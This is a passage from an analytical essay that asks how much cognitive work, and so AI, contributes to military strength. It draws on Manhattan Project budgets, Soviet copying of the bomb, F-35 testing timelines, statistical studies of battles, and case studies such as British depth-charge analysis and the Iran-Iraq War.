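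| Oak Ridge (mostly uranium enrichment) | $1,188m | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium production) | $390m | 21% |
| Special materials, chiefly uranium | $103m | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | $74m | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70m | 4% |
| Overhead and heavy water plants | $64m | 3% |

Adding the other research and the Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge to Los Alamos raises the share to 9%. Even that overstates the spending on thinking, because half of the Los Alamos money went on what the official history calls "plant", which the historian Alex Wellerstein takes to mean start-up costs such as construction. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein 2013) attributes nearly three-quarters of the whole project's cost to plant. Wellerstein thinks this also explains why Germany never came close to a bomb. German physicists were not far behind in their understanding, but Germany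 never began an industrial programme.

Somebody also had to invent the plants, because no one had ever separated uranium isotopes by the kilogram or run a reactor large enough to make plutonium for weapons. In a reply to a reader, Wellerstein notes that by the start of 1947 the project's patent officers had recorded 5,600 inventions in 493 subject classes, covering everything from raw ore to the finished bomb. He considers the plants' chemistry, metallurgy and engineering know-how to have been the hard part, and adds that official accounts left them out because they were secret. The Oak Ridge and Hanford totals include the salaries of the people who did this work, but don't separate them from construction costs. The 4% therefore covers only one laboratory. Cognitive work made up a larger share of the whole project's cost, but nobody seems to have calculated how much larger.

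The Manhattan Project also spent heavily on alternatives. It built three kinds of enrichment plant because nobody knew which would work best, and heavy water plants in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors. The electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge took a quarter of the budget, and its operators shut down most of it soon after the war because gaseous diffusion was cheaper. Better foresight in 1942 might have saved a lot of that money. But thinking alone could not have shown whether gaseous diffusion would work, because it depended on a porous metal barrier that engineers perfected only through years of trial.

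J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that without scientists there would have been no bomb, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Design and plant were economic complements, so without the 4% spent at Los Alamos, the other 96% would have produced no weapon.

### What a stolen design is worth

Espionage offers a rough test of how much design contributes to arming. A spy gives an army the product of someone else's cognitive work with little effort of its own, much as a very capable AI might, but the army still has to do the rest of the work of arming itself.

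In June 1945 the Los Alamos physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. This was only part of what the Soviets obtained. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of excerpts from Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of reports in the secret police's safes after the war. Soviet designers set out to copy the American bomb, and they had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support. They still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

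The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi explain much of this by tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argue that if all the designers retired without training successors, the world would in an important sense have "uninvented" the bomb, and later builders would have to repeat something like the original invention.

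They base this on the history of Los Alamos, on the way the bomb spread, and on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. The version of the study in MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines* describes five lectures that the physicist Robert Serber gave to the first recruits in April 1943. The idea of the bomb was essentially complete by then, and the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because its task would be too easy. But the work took several thousand staff and more than two years, mainly because the physicists had underestimated the engineering.

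Britain had an even better starting point than the Soviet Union, because several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. According to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary by Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995), the British copy also took longer than the original and differed significantly from it. Iraq later bought much of its equipment abroad, but its staff needed time to learn to run it.

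It is unclear how much of the Soviet delay was due to missing skill. The first Soviet production reactor started up only in June 1948, and the bomb test followed fourteen months later, so the supply of plutonium was probably the main constraint. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing plutonium took a massive effort in a country ruined by war. They also concede that civilian nuclear industries can supply some of the relevant skills, and that there may be simpler routes to a crude bomb. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the stolen papers most likely sped up the Soviet programme. A ready-made design seems to save an imitator time and mistakes but leave most of the work to be done.

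*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that imitation has since become much harder. In their view, copying is worthwhile only if the imitator can acquire the necessary industry fairly easily and the innovator's know-how spreads. Both conditions held before the First World War. In 1905 the Japanese navy relied mostly on British-built warships, but by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than Britain's own. Gilli and Gilli think neither condition holds for a stealth fighter, because aircraft have become so much more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 had 5.6 million in 2015.

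A system with n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interfere with each other, which is about 45,000 pairs for 300 components and 45 billion for 300,000. Most pairs never interact, but someone has to find out which ones do. In *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (War on the Rocks), Gilli and Gilli describe 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code as a relatively small error rate. At that rate, the F-35's software would contain about 33,000 defects.

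The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that their argument neglects the arms trade and legal barriers to copying, such as export controls and patents. If law helps hold China back, complexity explains less than they claim. An older paper, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, attributes China's better weapons to improved manufacturing and foreign technology, some of it stolen. It adds that outside a few fields such as missiles, China could by then manufacture modern weapons but not yet develop them. For a country in that position, design is the scarce input, and AI that supplied it would be very valuable. China has also flown two new types of tailless combat aircraft since late 2024, though a flight is weak evidence of how well the engines, sensors and software work.

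This evidence probably understates how much AI could help an imitator. An imitator cannot learn from stolen blueprints why a casting has cracked, but a capable AI could suggest a cause from photographs. When MacKenzie called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human skill into machines, programmers mostly had to spell out the rules. Current AI learns from examples, so it can pick up skills that nobody has put into words if somebody has recorded people using them. Few factories record their best welders' work in enough detail for that.

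### From idea to squadron

The F-35 shows how long a modern weapon can take to develop. In November 1996 the Pentagon chose Boeing and Lockheed Martin to build competing demonstrators. Lockheed won in October 2001, and the first F-35 flew in December 2006. The Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in July 2015. Design, including building the demonstrators and a first aircraft, took about ten years, and flight testing up to the first squadron took another eight and a half. Certification continued long after that, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production only in March 2024. Tooling wasn't a separate stage because Lockheed set up production during testing, so mechanics had to modify finished aircraft when a test exposed a fault.

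The stages each mixed cognitive and physical work. Engineers spent much of the test period rewriting software, which AI could speed up, and part of the first ten years on machining and assembly. But even if AI had cut those ten years to nothing, flight testing at the pace of the time would still have taken eight and a half years.

Some of the delay comes from the number of flights needed to show that an engine is reliable. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli note that a 0.1% probability of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. If that means one failure per 1,000 flights, an engine with that failure rate would still have about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of completing 3,000 flights without failing. Testers with no other evidence would therefore need about 3,000 faultless flights to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. Ten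 aircraft that each fly once a day would take 300 days. Clever use of bench tests and records from similar engines can reduce the number of flights, but someone has to collect those data first.

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, applies this kind of reasoning to AGI in a Modern War Institute article. He describes weapon development as a cycle. Battlefield observations prompt ideas, research establishes the science, engineers design and build prototypes, testers check them, and factories produce the weapons for troops, whose experience starts the cycle again. He writes that skilled human intelligence is now the scarcest input at every step. AGI would make skilled intelligence abundant and could cut the time innovation takes from decades to weeks. Laboratories, test ranges, production lines and links to the battlefield would then be scarce, and the country that had built them in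 advance would gain most.

He therefore wants the Pentagon to buy cheaper weapons with short lives in steady quantities, so that manufacturers get used to changing designs, and to pay for this by spending less on maintaining old weapons. He would build drones now, even with imperfect software, so that the hardware is ready when the software improves. He would also connect every platform to satellites that can send the data from a two-week submarine mission to a data centre within seconds.

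Lavelle's historical example is the P-51 Mustang, an American fighter that performed poorly at altitude until engineers gave it the British Merlin engine. The dates fit his argument well. A Rolls-Royce test pilot suggested the change in the spring of 1942, a converted Mustang flew that October, and the new version entered combat in December 1943. Design and conversion took about six months, and production and deployment took fourteen. A single good idea could add so much capability so quickly because factories were already making both the airframe and the engine.

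Lavelle gives no data for his argument and doesn't say which steps would take weeks. His claim that robots will stay clumsy is the hardest part to judge. If AGI soon made them dexterous, the inputs he considers scarce would become less scarce. Lacey points out in Small Wars Journal that critics raised the same bottleneck objection to earlier forecasts such as Aschenbrenner's, whose timelines he considers remarkably accurate so far. But even an accurate forecast of when AI models will improve doesn't show how soon a new aircraft will pass its tests.

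The 2027 request follows Lavelle's advice only in part. It includes $39 billion for drones and the capacity to make them. But the separate appropriation for operational testing, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, would fall from $336 million to $112 million. Most test ranges get their money elsewhere in the research account, so the cut would reduce independent oversight more than testing itself.

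### AI-assisted design and the limits of simulation

Companies have claimed large gains in design speed, but they rarely isolate what AI contributed. Anduril, an American arms company, flew its YFQ-44A drone fighter in October 2025 and said it had taken 556 days to get from a blank sheet to first flight. The flight is documented, and the pace is several times faster than the F-35's. But the YFQ-44A is a much simpler aircraft with no pilot, and Anduril published nothing that would separate the effect of AI from the effects of a simpler design and a smaller organisation.

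LEAP 71, an engineering firm in Dubai, comes closer to automated design. In 2024 it successfully test-fired a small rocket engine generated by its software, Noyron. The company says that less than two weeks passed between the final specification and the start of manufacturing. Noyron relies on rules and physics that engineers wrote into it, so the example is better evidence about automation in general than about recent AI. Measuring marginal return would require having two teams design the same weapon, one with AI and one without, and then testing both designs.

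Simulation could help more if it let designers skip physical tests, as it already has to some extent. In the 1940s, physicists correctly calculated that an atomic bomb would be at least a thousand times as powerful as a chemical one. The United States dropped the gun-type bomb on Hiroshima without testing the complete weapon, though the physicists insisted on testing the more intricate plutonium design. The last part of the F-35's operational trials took place in a simulator because no test range could reproduce enough modern air defences. Making the simulator realistic enough took years longer than planned, which delayed the decision on full-rate production.

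Nuclear weapons are the longest-running case of weapons work without full tests. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, and its laboratories vouch for the stockpile with simulations and smaller experiments. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) found that the designers were uneasy about this, and that even replacing the epoxy in an ageing weapon could frighten a design team that could no longer test the result. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed used programs of up to a million lines but insisted that human judgement was still necessary.

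The method appears to have worked so far, but it has been applied to designs the laboratories had already tested, and they could check their computer programs against data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions. A new design would take the simulation beyond those data. MacKenzie reports that many designers were apprehensive about certifying new weapons by simulation.

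## Statistical studies of battles and wars

Budgets show how much an army spends on thinking, but not whether the army that thinks better wins. Political scientists and military analysts have searched the records of past battles and wars for differences between the two sides that tend to go with success. These studies measure explained variation, so their results depend on what happened to vary among the cases, as with the forty drone brigades.

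In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle sorted the usual explanations of victory into three groups. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), these stress numbers, technology or force employment. Biddle thought all three had weak empirical support. For example, nobody had confirmed the old rule that an attacker needs three times as many troops as the defender.

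### How to score a battle

Winning is the obvious measure of success, but it doesn't show how a side's losses compared with the enemy's. The Soviet Union won the Winter War of 1939–40 while suffering more than five casualties for every Finnish one, and the United States won the Gulf War while suffering fewer than three for every hundred Iraqi ones. Analysts therefore often use the loss-exchange ratio, which is one side's casualties divided by the other's. It measures how well troops fight, soldier for soldier, but not whether they achieved anything.

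Many studies use one database, compiled for the US Army by an organisation that the American colonel Trevor Dupuy founded. *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (Beckley, 2010) uses a corrected version with 381 battles since 1900. These battles come from only 18 of the twentieth century's 46 interstate wars. The United States, Germany or Israel fought in 85% of them, and only one is from the Vietnam War.

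Dupuy also tried to put a number on fighting quality. His model worked out each side's combat power from its troops and weapons, with adjustments for factors such as terrain, posture and surprise. He then compared the model's ratio of power with the ratio implied by what happened:

combat effectiveness value = actual ratio ÷ predicted ratio.

He estimated that in the Second World War, 100 German soldiers fought as effectively as about 120 of the Americans and British they faced. The Western Allies could offset this advantage by bringing about 20% more troops.

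The figure is whatever the model leaves unexplained, so it includes leadership and training but also every error in the model. If Dupuy underrated German machine guns, the mistake would look like German skill. The Dupuy Institute says he set his values for surprise by judgement and never checked them against his data.

In 1996 the Dupuy Institute tested a later version of the model on 76 battalion-sized engagements (*TDI Friday Read*). *The First Test of the TNDM Battalion-Level Validations* (Lawrence, 1997) describes one failure, at Tu-Vu in Vietnam, where a Viet Minh force of 7,000 attacked 420 Moroccan soldiers in French service and took the position. The model predicted a successful defence, even when Lawrence gave the Viet Minh an effectiveness value of 1.2. It also predicted 208 Viet Minh casualties, but there were 1,200. Lawrence concludes that the model can't predict the extreme losses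 that follow when one side will attack at any cost. That willingness is a part of military capability that is neither materiel nor analysis.

### The modern system

Biddle's own theory starts from the growing deadliness of weapons, which since about 1900 has made it suicidal for large groups to move in the open. By 1918, armies had worked out a way to survive, which he calls the modern system. *Transformation* (Owens 2006), a review of Biddle's book, quotes the full definition. In a single fight, soldiers use cover and concealment, spread out, and advance in small groups that find their own way forward, while other troops fire to keep the enemy's heads down (suppression). Infantry, tanks and artillery make up for each other's weaknesses (combined arms). Across a campaign, a force arranges its positions in depth, holds back reserves, and concentrates at a few points while thinning its line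 elsewhere.

The system works by reducing exposure. Suppose enemy weapons hit 2% of exposed soldiers per hour. An army that exposes half its troops loses 1% of them an hour, and one that exposes 5% loses 0.1%. If weapons become ten times as deadly, the first army loses 10% an hour and the second only 1%. According to the book's first chapter, excerpted on Perlego, deadlier weapons widen the gap between armies that can and cannot use the system, but change surprisingly little when both sides use it. The chapter adds that superior numbers can be decisive or nearly irrelevant, because an exposed army may not survive long enough to use them. Yigit's *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes* found that casualty rates in major battles fell over four centuries while troops spread out more, which fits the general idea.

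Some armies do without the system even though it seems to work so well. Biddle's explanation, as Owens reports it, is that the system is complicated and has political costs. Small groups can't find their own way forward unless junior officers are free to make decisions, and an autocrat may not want them to be.

Biddle tested the theory on three operations that seemed to favour rival theories. When Operation Michael began in March 1918, technology still favoured the defender, and attacks on the Western Front had failed for more than three years. German infantry broke through anyway and advanced about 40 miles in places, because small groups bypassed strongpoints and the British had crowded too many troops into their forward positions. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British had command of the air and far more tanks than the Germans facing them. They sent the tanks forward in dense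 columns with too little infantry, and a German defence several miles deep stopped them within three days. The third case is Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq, which is Aschenbrenner's example of a technological lead.

Biddle had already offered a different reading of Desert Storm in 1996. According to Owens, he argued that coalition technology mainly made Iraqi mistakes more damaging, and so magnified the effect of a difference in skill. To test this, he used a computer simulation of 73 Easting, a battle on 26 February 1991 in which an American cavalry regiment destroyed much of an Iraqi Republican Guard brigade with almost no losses. Iraqi outposts had given no proper warning, and tank crews had piled sand around their vehicles instead of digging them in. In the simulation, American losses rose when he removed the Americans' best equipment, and also when he kept it but corrected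 the Iraqi mistakes.

This experiment comes closer to measuring marginal return than anything else in the book, because it changes one factor and holds the rest fixed. It suggests that technology and skill were complements in 1991, and that neither alone would have produced such a lopsided result. But any errors in how the simulation models tanks and people carry over to its findings. Forecasters using the best methods available before the war badly overestimated American casualties. Beckley says the best forecast was too high by a factor of three, Owens says a factor of two, and both say most forecasts were more than ten times too high.

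### Testing the theory on more cases

Biddle's statistical chapter is less direct than his case studies because battle databases seldom record how troops moved or hid. He mostly tested how well material factors predict results, and concluded that standard measures of capability do no better than a coin flip. Beckley objects that part of this test was unfair, because casualty ratios reflect the quality of soldiers, whereas the indicators Biddle tested mostly reflect their quantity, and countries with huge armies often rely on numbers to make up for poor quality. Beckley also notes that when Biddle measured ground gained instead of casualties, a material factor did matter, namely the number of defenders relative to the length of the front.

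In *What Determines Military Victory?* (2012), the political scientists Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz tried to fill the gap by recording force employment directly. They coded how far each side in a set of battles used the modern system and whether it won, and found support for Biddle's claim that using the system helps. But they chose battles that had turned out to be decisive, and they recorded outcomes only as victory or defeat. They counted Lang Son in 1979 as a Chinese victory over Vietnam, although Vietnamese resistance there helped persuade China not to go on to Hanoi.

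Coding force employment after the fact can also introduce bias, because a researcher who knows that an attack failed is more likely to notice that the tanks outran their infantry. It would be better to measure what troops do separately from how the battle ends. A RAND dissertation tries this with data from the US Army's National Training Center, where instruments record mock battles between real units. Its measures include how often weapons hit, how fast they fire and how far a unit spreads out. However, soldiers in these mock battles do not fear being killed, as they would in real combat.

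That may be a large omission. *Blitzkrieg reconsidered?* (2015) applied Biddle's formal model to the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, and the model's predictions did not match the result. The article suggests that technique and tactics may not be enough to explain what happens in battle, and proposes morale and unit cohesion as further explanations.

Owens mainly objects that the side that fights better can still lose the war. He writes that most military historians think the German army outfought its enemies in both world wars, but that Allied material superiority and Germany's bad strategic choices outweighed this. The historian Lawrence Freedman made a similar point in the title of his 2005 review, *A Theory of Battle or a Theory of War?* The German case counts partly against the claim about AI, because good tactics failed to overcome a shortage of material, and partly for it, because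 bad strategy is a failure of cognitive work.

### Wealth

Beckley thinks that most studies of fighting quality had missed its main cause, which is economic development. In his account, rich countries make better equipment and keep it running, and they can afford to use it in training. They also have more experienced managers, whom armies need for supply and planning. He takes the loss-exchange ratio in each battle and uses regression, a method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The table gives the share of variation in the ratio that three of his regressions explain:

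| Factors included | Battles | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head and military spending per soldier | 322 | 25% |
| Troops, weapons, schooling, religion, democracy and coups | 223 | 42% |
| The same, plus income per head | 223 | 46% |

In the last regression, an attacker with twice the defender's income per head suffers about 27% fewer casualties for each one it inflicts than an attacker whose income per head equals the defender's. (This assumes that Beckley used natural logarithms.) The margin of error is wide, from about 12% to 40%. Years of schooling mattered only until he included income. Democracies and countries with recent coups fought worse than their wealth would suggest.

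Beckley calls development the primary determinant of effectiveness, but these figures don't support so strong a claim. Adding income raises the explained share by only four percentage points, because the other variables already predict about 89% of the differences in income, by his own diagnostic. He points out that this is below the usual threshold for concern, but it leaves little independent variation from which to estimate income's effect. When he measured development by energy use or steel production instead, it was no longer statistically significant once he also controlled for religion. More than half the variation in effectiveness also remains unexplained.

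It's also hard to say how much of the effect of wealth is cognitive. Countries with higher income per head can afford more engineers and staff officers, but also more spare parts, practice ammunition and medicine. Beckley credits part of the American victory in the Pacific to soldiers who stayed healthy while disease ravaged the Japanese. The result for schooling doesn't show that thinking is unimportant either, since years in primary and secondary school are a poor measure of the quality of an army's plans.

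In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Beckley turned this into a rough measure of national power, GDP multiplied by GDP per head. His earlier article shows why economic size alone can mislead. In 1850 Britain's economy was half the size of India's, but its income per head was four times as high. By Beckley's measure, Britain was therefore twice as powerful, which fits better with British rule in India. He reports that the measure predicts the winners of past wars and disputes better than GDP alone.

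*Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared wealth, democracy and military capability as predictors of victory in interstate wars, and found that relative military capability was the strongest and most consistent. This conflicts with Beckley less than it seems to, because a country can win by having more soldiers even if each one fights less well. The article also found that the apparent advantage of democracies depended on whether Israel counted as Western, a sign that the data are thin.

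### Divided armies

The political scientist Jason Lyall looks at the people inside the army. His book *Divided Armies* (2020) argues that states which mistreat some of their ethnic groups, and then conscript them, get armies that fight badly. Wavell Room (2021) describes his measure, the military inequality coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for perfect inequality. It is a weighted average:

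coefficient = p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + …

Here p is a group's share of the army, and t is the state's treatment of that group: 0 for full membership, 0.5 for discrimination and 1 for violent repression. If 50% of an army's soldiers come from groups with full membership, 30% from groups that face discrimination and 20% from violently repressed groups, the army scores (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.35.

Lyall's team built a new database of conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, partly to avoid the bias towards great powers. NDU Press reports that 134 coders used sources in 21 languages to produce 825 observations. Lyall scored each army on four problems: losing more soldiers than it killed, mass desertion, mass defection, and using violence to make its own troops fight. All four become more common as inequality rises.

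The battle of Omdurman, in Sudan in 1898, shows how open such evidence is to interpretation. Beckley cites it as a triumph of technology, in which a British-led army with machine guns and modern rifles killed 11,000 Mahdist fighters and lost 49. But Lyall said in EGAP's *Q&A with Members* that nearly two-thirds of the Mahdist soldiers came from groups their ruler had repressed, and that the army killed some of its own men to make the rest fight. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Jason Lyall's "Divided Armies"*, the commanders chose a massed frontal attack partly because it left fewer chances to desert. In Biddle's theory, a key factor would be the exposure of men advancing in a mass. These accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that better tactical advice might not have helped much, because a commander who fears desertion can't easily order his men to disperse.

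In *Roundtable XII-11* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of the book, Alexander Downes points out that many fairly equal armies also did badly. About a quarter of the armies in the lowest band of inequality, 119 of them, lost more soldiers than they killed, and 99 suffered mass desertion. Equality may therefore be necessary for fighting well, but it isn't sufficient. Downes also suggests that rulers who feel threatened by other ethnic groups may be more likely to repress them, in which case the threat would be the deeper cause. Another reviewer, Yuri Zhukov, wants the theory to take account of divisions in the enemy's army as well.

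### Biddle on Ukraine

Biddle extended his argument to Ukraine in *Back in the Trenches*, a 2023 article in *Foreign Affairs*, which claimed that new technology had not revolutionised the war. Armies had suffered heavy tank losses before, for instance. The British began the battle of Amiens in August 1918 with 414 tanks and had only six fit for action four days later, yet tanks remained useful for the rest of the century. Attacks in Ukraine succeeded or failed much as his theory would predict. The Ukrainian army broke through thin Russian lines near Kharkiv in September 2022, but in the summer of 2023 it stalled in front of deep, well-prepared defences in the south.

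Small drones have since become far more numerous, and by most estimates they now cause the majority of casualties. They can follow a single soldier into a trench, so the cover and dispersion that Biddle recommends protect less than they did. He could answer that both armies have responded by dispersing and hiding even more, as his theory predicts. But if every weapon that makes armies disperse and hide more counts as support for the theory, it is hard to say what would count against it. Lawfare asks whether Lyall's theory could also explain part of Russia's poor performance, given the social and economic inequalities in its ranks.

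### From past battles to AI

This research often finds that armies with better skills beat armies with more equipment, but skill in this sense is only partly cognitive. When a squad crosses a field under fire, somebody has to work out the route and the timing, which is cognitive work. The soldiers also have to get up and run despite their fear, and trust their comrades to keep firing. Beckley describes skill as highly perishable, and says that units preserve it by constant drill and academies support it by building trust. Downes notes that three of Lyall's four measures concern the will to fight, and only one concerns skill.

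An AI staff officer would improve the route and the timing but would do less for trust or courage, at least in an army of people. A drone doesn't desert or need to trust anyone, and what has to be drilled into a soldier can be copied into it as software. Autonomous weapons could therefore turn some of the non-cognitive part of skill into cognitive work. None of these databases includes an army of machines, so they can't show how well one would fight.

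These studies also lack data at the top of the range, because every general and staff officer in them was human. Suppose that planning ability among those officers ran from 80 to 120 on some scale, and that each extra point cut losses by half a percent. A regression line fitted to that range would be of very little use in predicting the results of a planner at 1,000. The benefit might level off at 130, once every plan was about as good as the terrain and supplies allowed, or it might grow if a much better planner found methods that no human army has tried.

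Selection also biases these studies. Beckley argues that wars tend to break out between opponents who are closely matched in some combination of strength and resolve, since a side that is sure to lose has reason to give in without fighting. The materially weaker side has won about half of modern wars, but this doesn't show that material strength is useless, because many hopeless wars never took place. The same selection effect would hide the effect of a very large advantage in intelligence, if any state had ever had one.

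The evidence is more informative about armies that fight badly for reasons AI could fix. If an army loses men because its officers can't coordinate artillery with infantry, software that coordinates them competently could help a great deal without being superhuman. An army that already coordinates them well would gain less. Where both sides have used the modern system, results have changed little over the past century, and nobody knows whether this is because better tactics aren't possible or because people haven't thought of them.

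## Case studies of military organisations

Statistical studies can show that one army fights better than another of similar strength, but they reveal little about why the less effective army doesn't copy what works. Case studies reveal more about this, because historians can often establish what commanders knew, what they ordered and who obeyed. But a handful of cases, picked partly because they are striking, can't show how common a pattern is.

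These case studies bear mainly on the premise that organising a force is cognitive work, and a good deal of it is. In the fictional drone brigade, crews report their hits, staff officers plan attacks, clerks schedule who flies and who sleeps, and supply officers decide how many batteries to send where. AI could help with all of this. It could merge forty reports and flag when three crews have claimed the same truck. It could also compare hundreds of plans instead of three, write a rota without gaps, and order extra batteries before the weather turns cold. Defense One (2025) describes the alternative, in which headquarters keep adding people to solve ever more complex problems, as the "Napoleonic staff trap". It argues that escaping the trap depends above all on teaching officers how AI agents work and how to build them.

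But an army also depends on obedience, trust, cohesion and agreement about who is in charge. A drone pilot may refuse to launch from an exposed roof. A crew may doubt that the neighbouring crew will cover its retreat, or stop functioning as a team after two of its members die. The brigade and a nearby artillery regiment may both want to control the reconnaissance drones. Better cognition could help a little with each of these problems. Clear orders are easier to obey, an honest record of who kept their promises gives people grounds for trust, and a sensible rota keeps friends together. Good analysis could also show the harm done by the dispute over the drones. But the pilot must still be willing to go onto the roof, and the artillery colonel may fully understand the harm and still refuse to give way.

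### Depth charges and convoys

British operational research (the scientific study of military operations) in the Second World War shows how much analysis can achieve when the difficulty is one of information. In 1941 British aircraft were attacking German submarines with depth charges set to explode about 100 feet down, because planners assumed that a submarine would see the aircraft about two minutes before the attack and dive to that depth.

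E. J. Williams, a physicist in Patrick Blackett's group, studied the attack reports and found that the depth charges were set to explode too deep. If a submarine had two minutes to dive, it also had time to turn, so the aircrew could only guess where to drop. They could easily aim at a submarine taken by surprise, but it was still near the surface, and the charge exploded far below it. Williams recommended a setting of 25 feet and predicted about two and a half times as many sinkings per attack.

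Histories of operational research usually report that attacks on submerged submarines sank 1% of them before the change to a shallower depth-charge setting and 7% afterwards. Blackett recalled that captured German crews thought the British had a more powerful explosive. They were partly right, because a stronger filling called Torpex came into use during the same period. The existing fuze also couldn't fire at 25 feet, so aircrews set the charges to 50 feet until engineers supplied a new fuze. The gain therefore wasn't purely cognitive, though the hardware change was small and cheap.

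The work on convoys needed no new hardware. The Admiralty had long thought large convoys too risky, but by Blackett's account, convoys averaging 32 ships had lost 2.5% of their ships, while those averaging 54 had lost 1.1%. A submarine was about as likely to find a small convoy as a large one, and once past the escorts it sank about the same number of ships either way. If 240 ships cross the ocean and each convoy loses two ships on average, six convoys of 40 lose twelve ships, while three convoys of 80 lose six. Combining two 40-ship convoys also let their escorts guard a single perimeter only about one-seventh longer than that of each original convoy.

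The Admiralty accepted larger convoys in the spring of 1943. Blackett later estimated that doing so a year earlier would have saved about 200 ships. More escorts, long-range aircraft and better radar arrived around the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the victory over the submarines came from analysis.

These are among the best examples of a high marginal return to thinking, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Crews made hundreds of similar attacks and recorded the results, everyone agreed on the aim, and the analysts could reach commanders willing to listen. The gains were also limited. A far more capable analyst than Williams could not have found a depth setting much better than 25 feet, although they might have found other mistakes he missed.

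### Rulers who weaken their own armies

Armies sometimes avoid a better method on purpose. In *The Dictator's Army*, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge (2015) attributes this to the threats that rulers face. A ruler who mainly fears a coup promotes officers for loyalty, restricts training, centralises command and discourages officers from talking to one another. These measures make a coup harder to organise, but they also make the army worse at fighting. A ruler who mainly fears a foreign army does the opposite, and only that ruler's army is likely to manage Biddle's modern system.

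*Explaining Military Effectiveness* (Talmadge 2011), the dissertation on which the book is based, tests the argument on two pairs of opponents that were similar in many other respects. North and South Vietnam had almost the same population and level of development, and the South received enormous American aid. Most southern units still fought poorly, but the South's 1st Division, whose leaders ran it better, fought about as well as northern units.

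The other pair is Iran and Iraq, which fought each other from 1980 to 1988. Iran had three times as many people and a larger economy, while Iraq had better weapons and stronger allies. Both governments distrusted their own officers. According to a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research centre, Saddam Hussein avoided realistic live-fire exercises because armed units marching around Iraq might offer a pretext for a coup. Iran's clerics distrusted the regular army, which the Shah had built up and Americans had trained. They trusted the Revolutionary Guard and the Basij, a volunteer militia, instead, and kept both under a separate chain of command.

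In February 1984 Iran attacked through the Howizeh Marshes, hoping to cut the road between Baghdad and Basra. The plan was promising because Iraqi commanders regarded the marshes as a natural barrier, and the boundary between two of their corps ran through them. Iran sent 50,000 to 150,000 men against 40,000 Iraqis. But most of the attackers were light infantry in small boats, with hardly any artillery or anti-tank weapons. Iran's tanks and guns belonged mainly to the regular army, and its divided command made it very difficult to combine them with the infantry. Iraqi heavy weapons drove the infantry back within a day, but Iran kept sending in more. By Talmadge's figures, Iran had 18,000 to 26,000 men killed and Iraq about 6,000. Iran's only gain was a pair of man-made islands at the edge of the marshes.

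A year later Iran tried again on almost the same ground. Its infantry advanced about 24 kilometres, bridged the Tigris and reached the road, once more without tank or artillery support. The Iraqis retook their positions within a week, but they didn't fight well either. They relied on fixed defences, massed firepower and poison gas, and rarely manoeuvred to surround an exposed enemy. Saddam took his army's heavy losses as a sign that it was fighting hard.

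In 1986 Saddam let the Republican Guard promote, train and command its soldiers much as Talmadge's theory recommends in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (2013), while the rest of the army carried on as before. By 1988 the Guard was winning quick battles against Iran, a larger and richer country, and these victories ended the war. Talmadge traces the reform to a change in how Saddam saw the threats around him. The difference between the Guard and other Iraqi units is hard to explain by culture or national wealth, which they shared. But Iran was exhausted by 1988, and Iraq was using nerve gas and receiving American intelligence, so the reform doesn't fully explain the victories.

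IDA's review of the Iran-Iraq War concludes that "cognitive factors, such as initiative and military professionalism" mattered more than muscle and technology. This is only weak evidence for the claim about AI, because neither side needed more intelligent staff officers to know that infantry should have artillery support. Good advice might have corrected one error of analysis by Iran's leaders, who credited early victories to the revolutionary forces although the regular units had fought noticeably better. Saddam's restrictions, by contrast, were a reasonable way to stay in power, and a more intelligent adviser might have recommended them too.

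AI could change this trade-off. Drones don't plot coups, so a ruler who relied on them might no longer have to choose between an army that won't overthrow him and one that fights well. But whoever controlled the software might be able to seize power with far fewer accomplices than a general needs today, so the ruler would have reason to be as suspicious of programmers as Saddam was of his officers.

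### Why German soldiers kept fighting

Iran's soldiers don't fit Talmadge's theory well. The theory predicts that bad practices will damage cohesion, but tens of thousands of men kept walking into Iraqi fire, which Talmadge admits is surprising. Better staff work doesn't obviously explain why soldiers keep fighting under such conditions.

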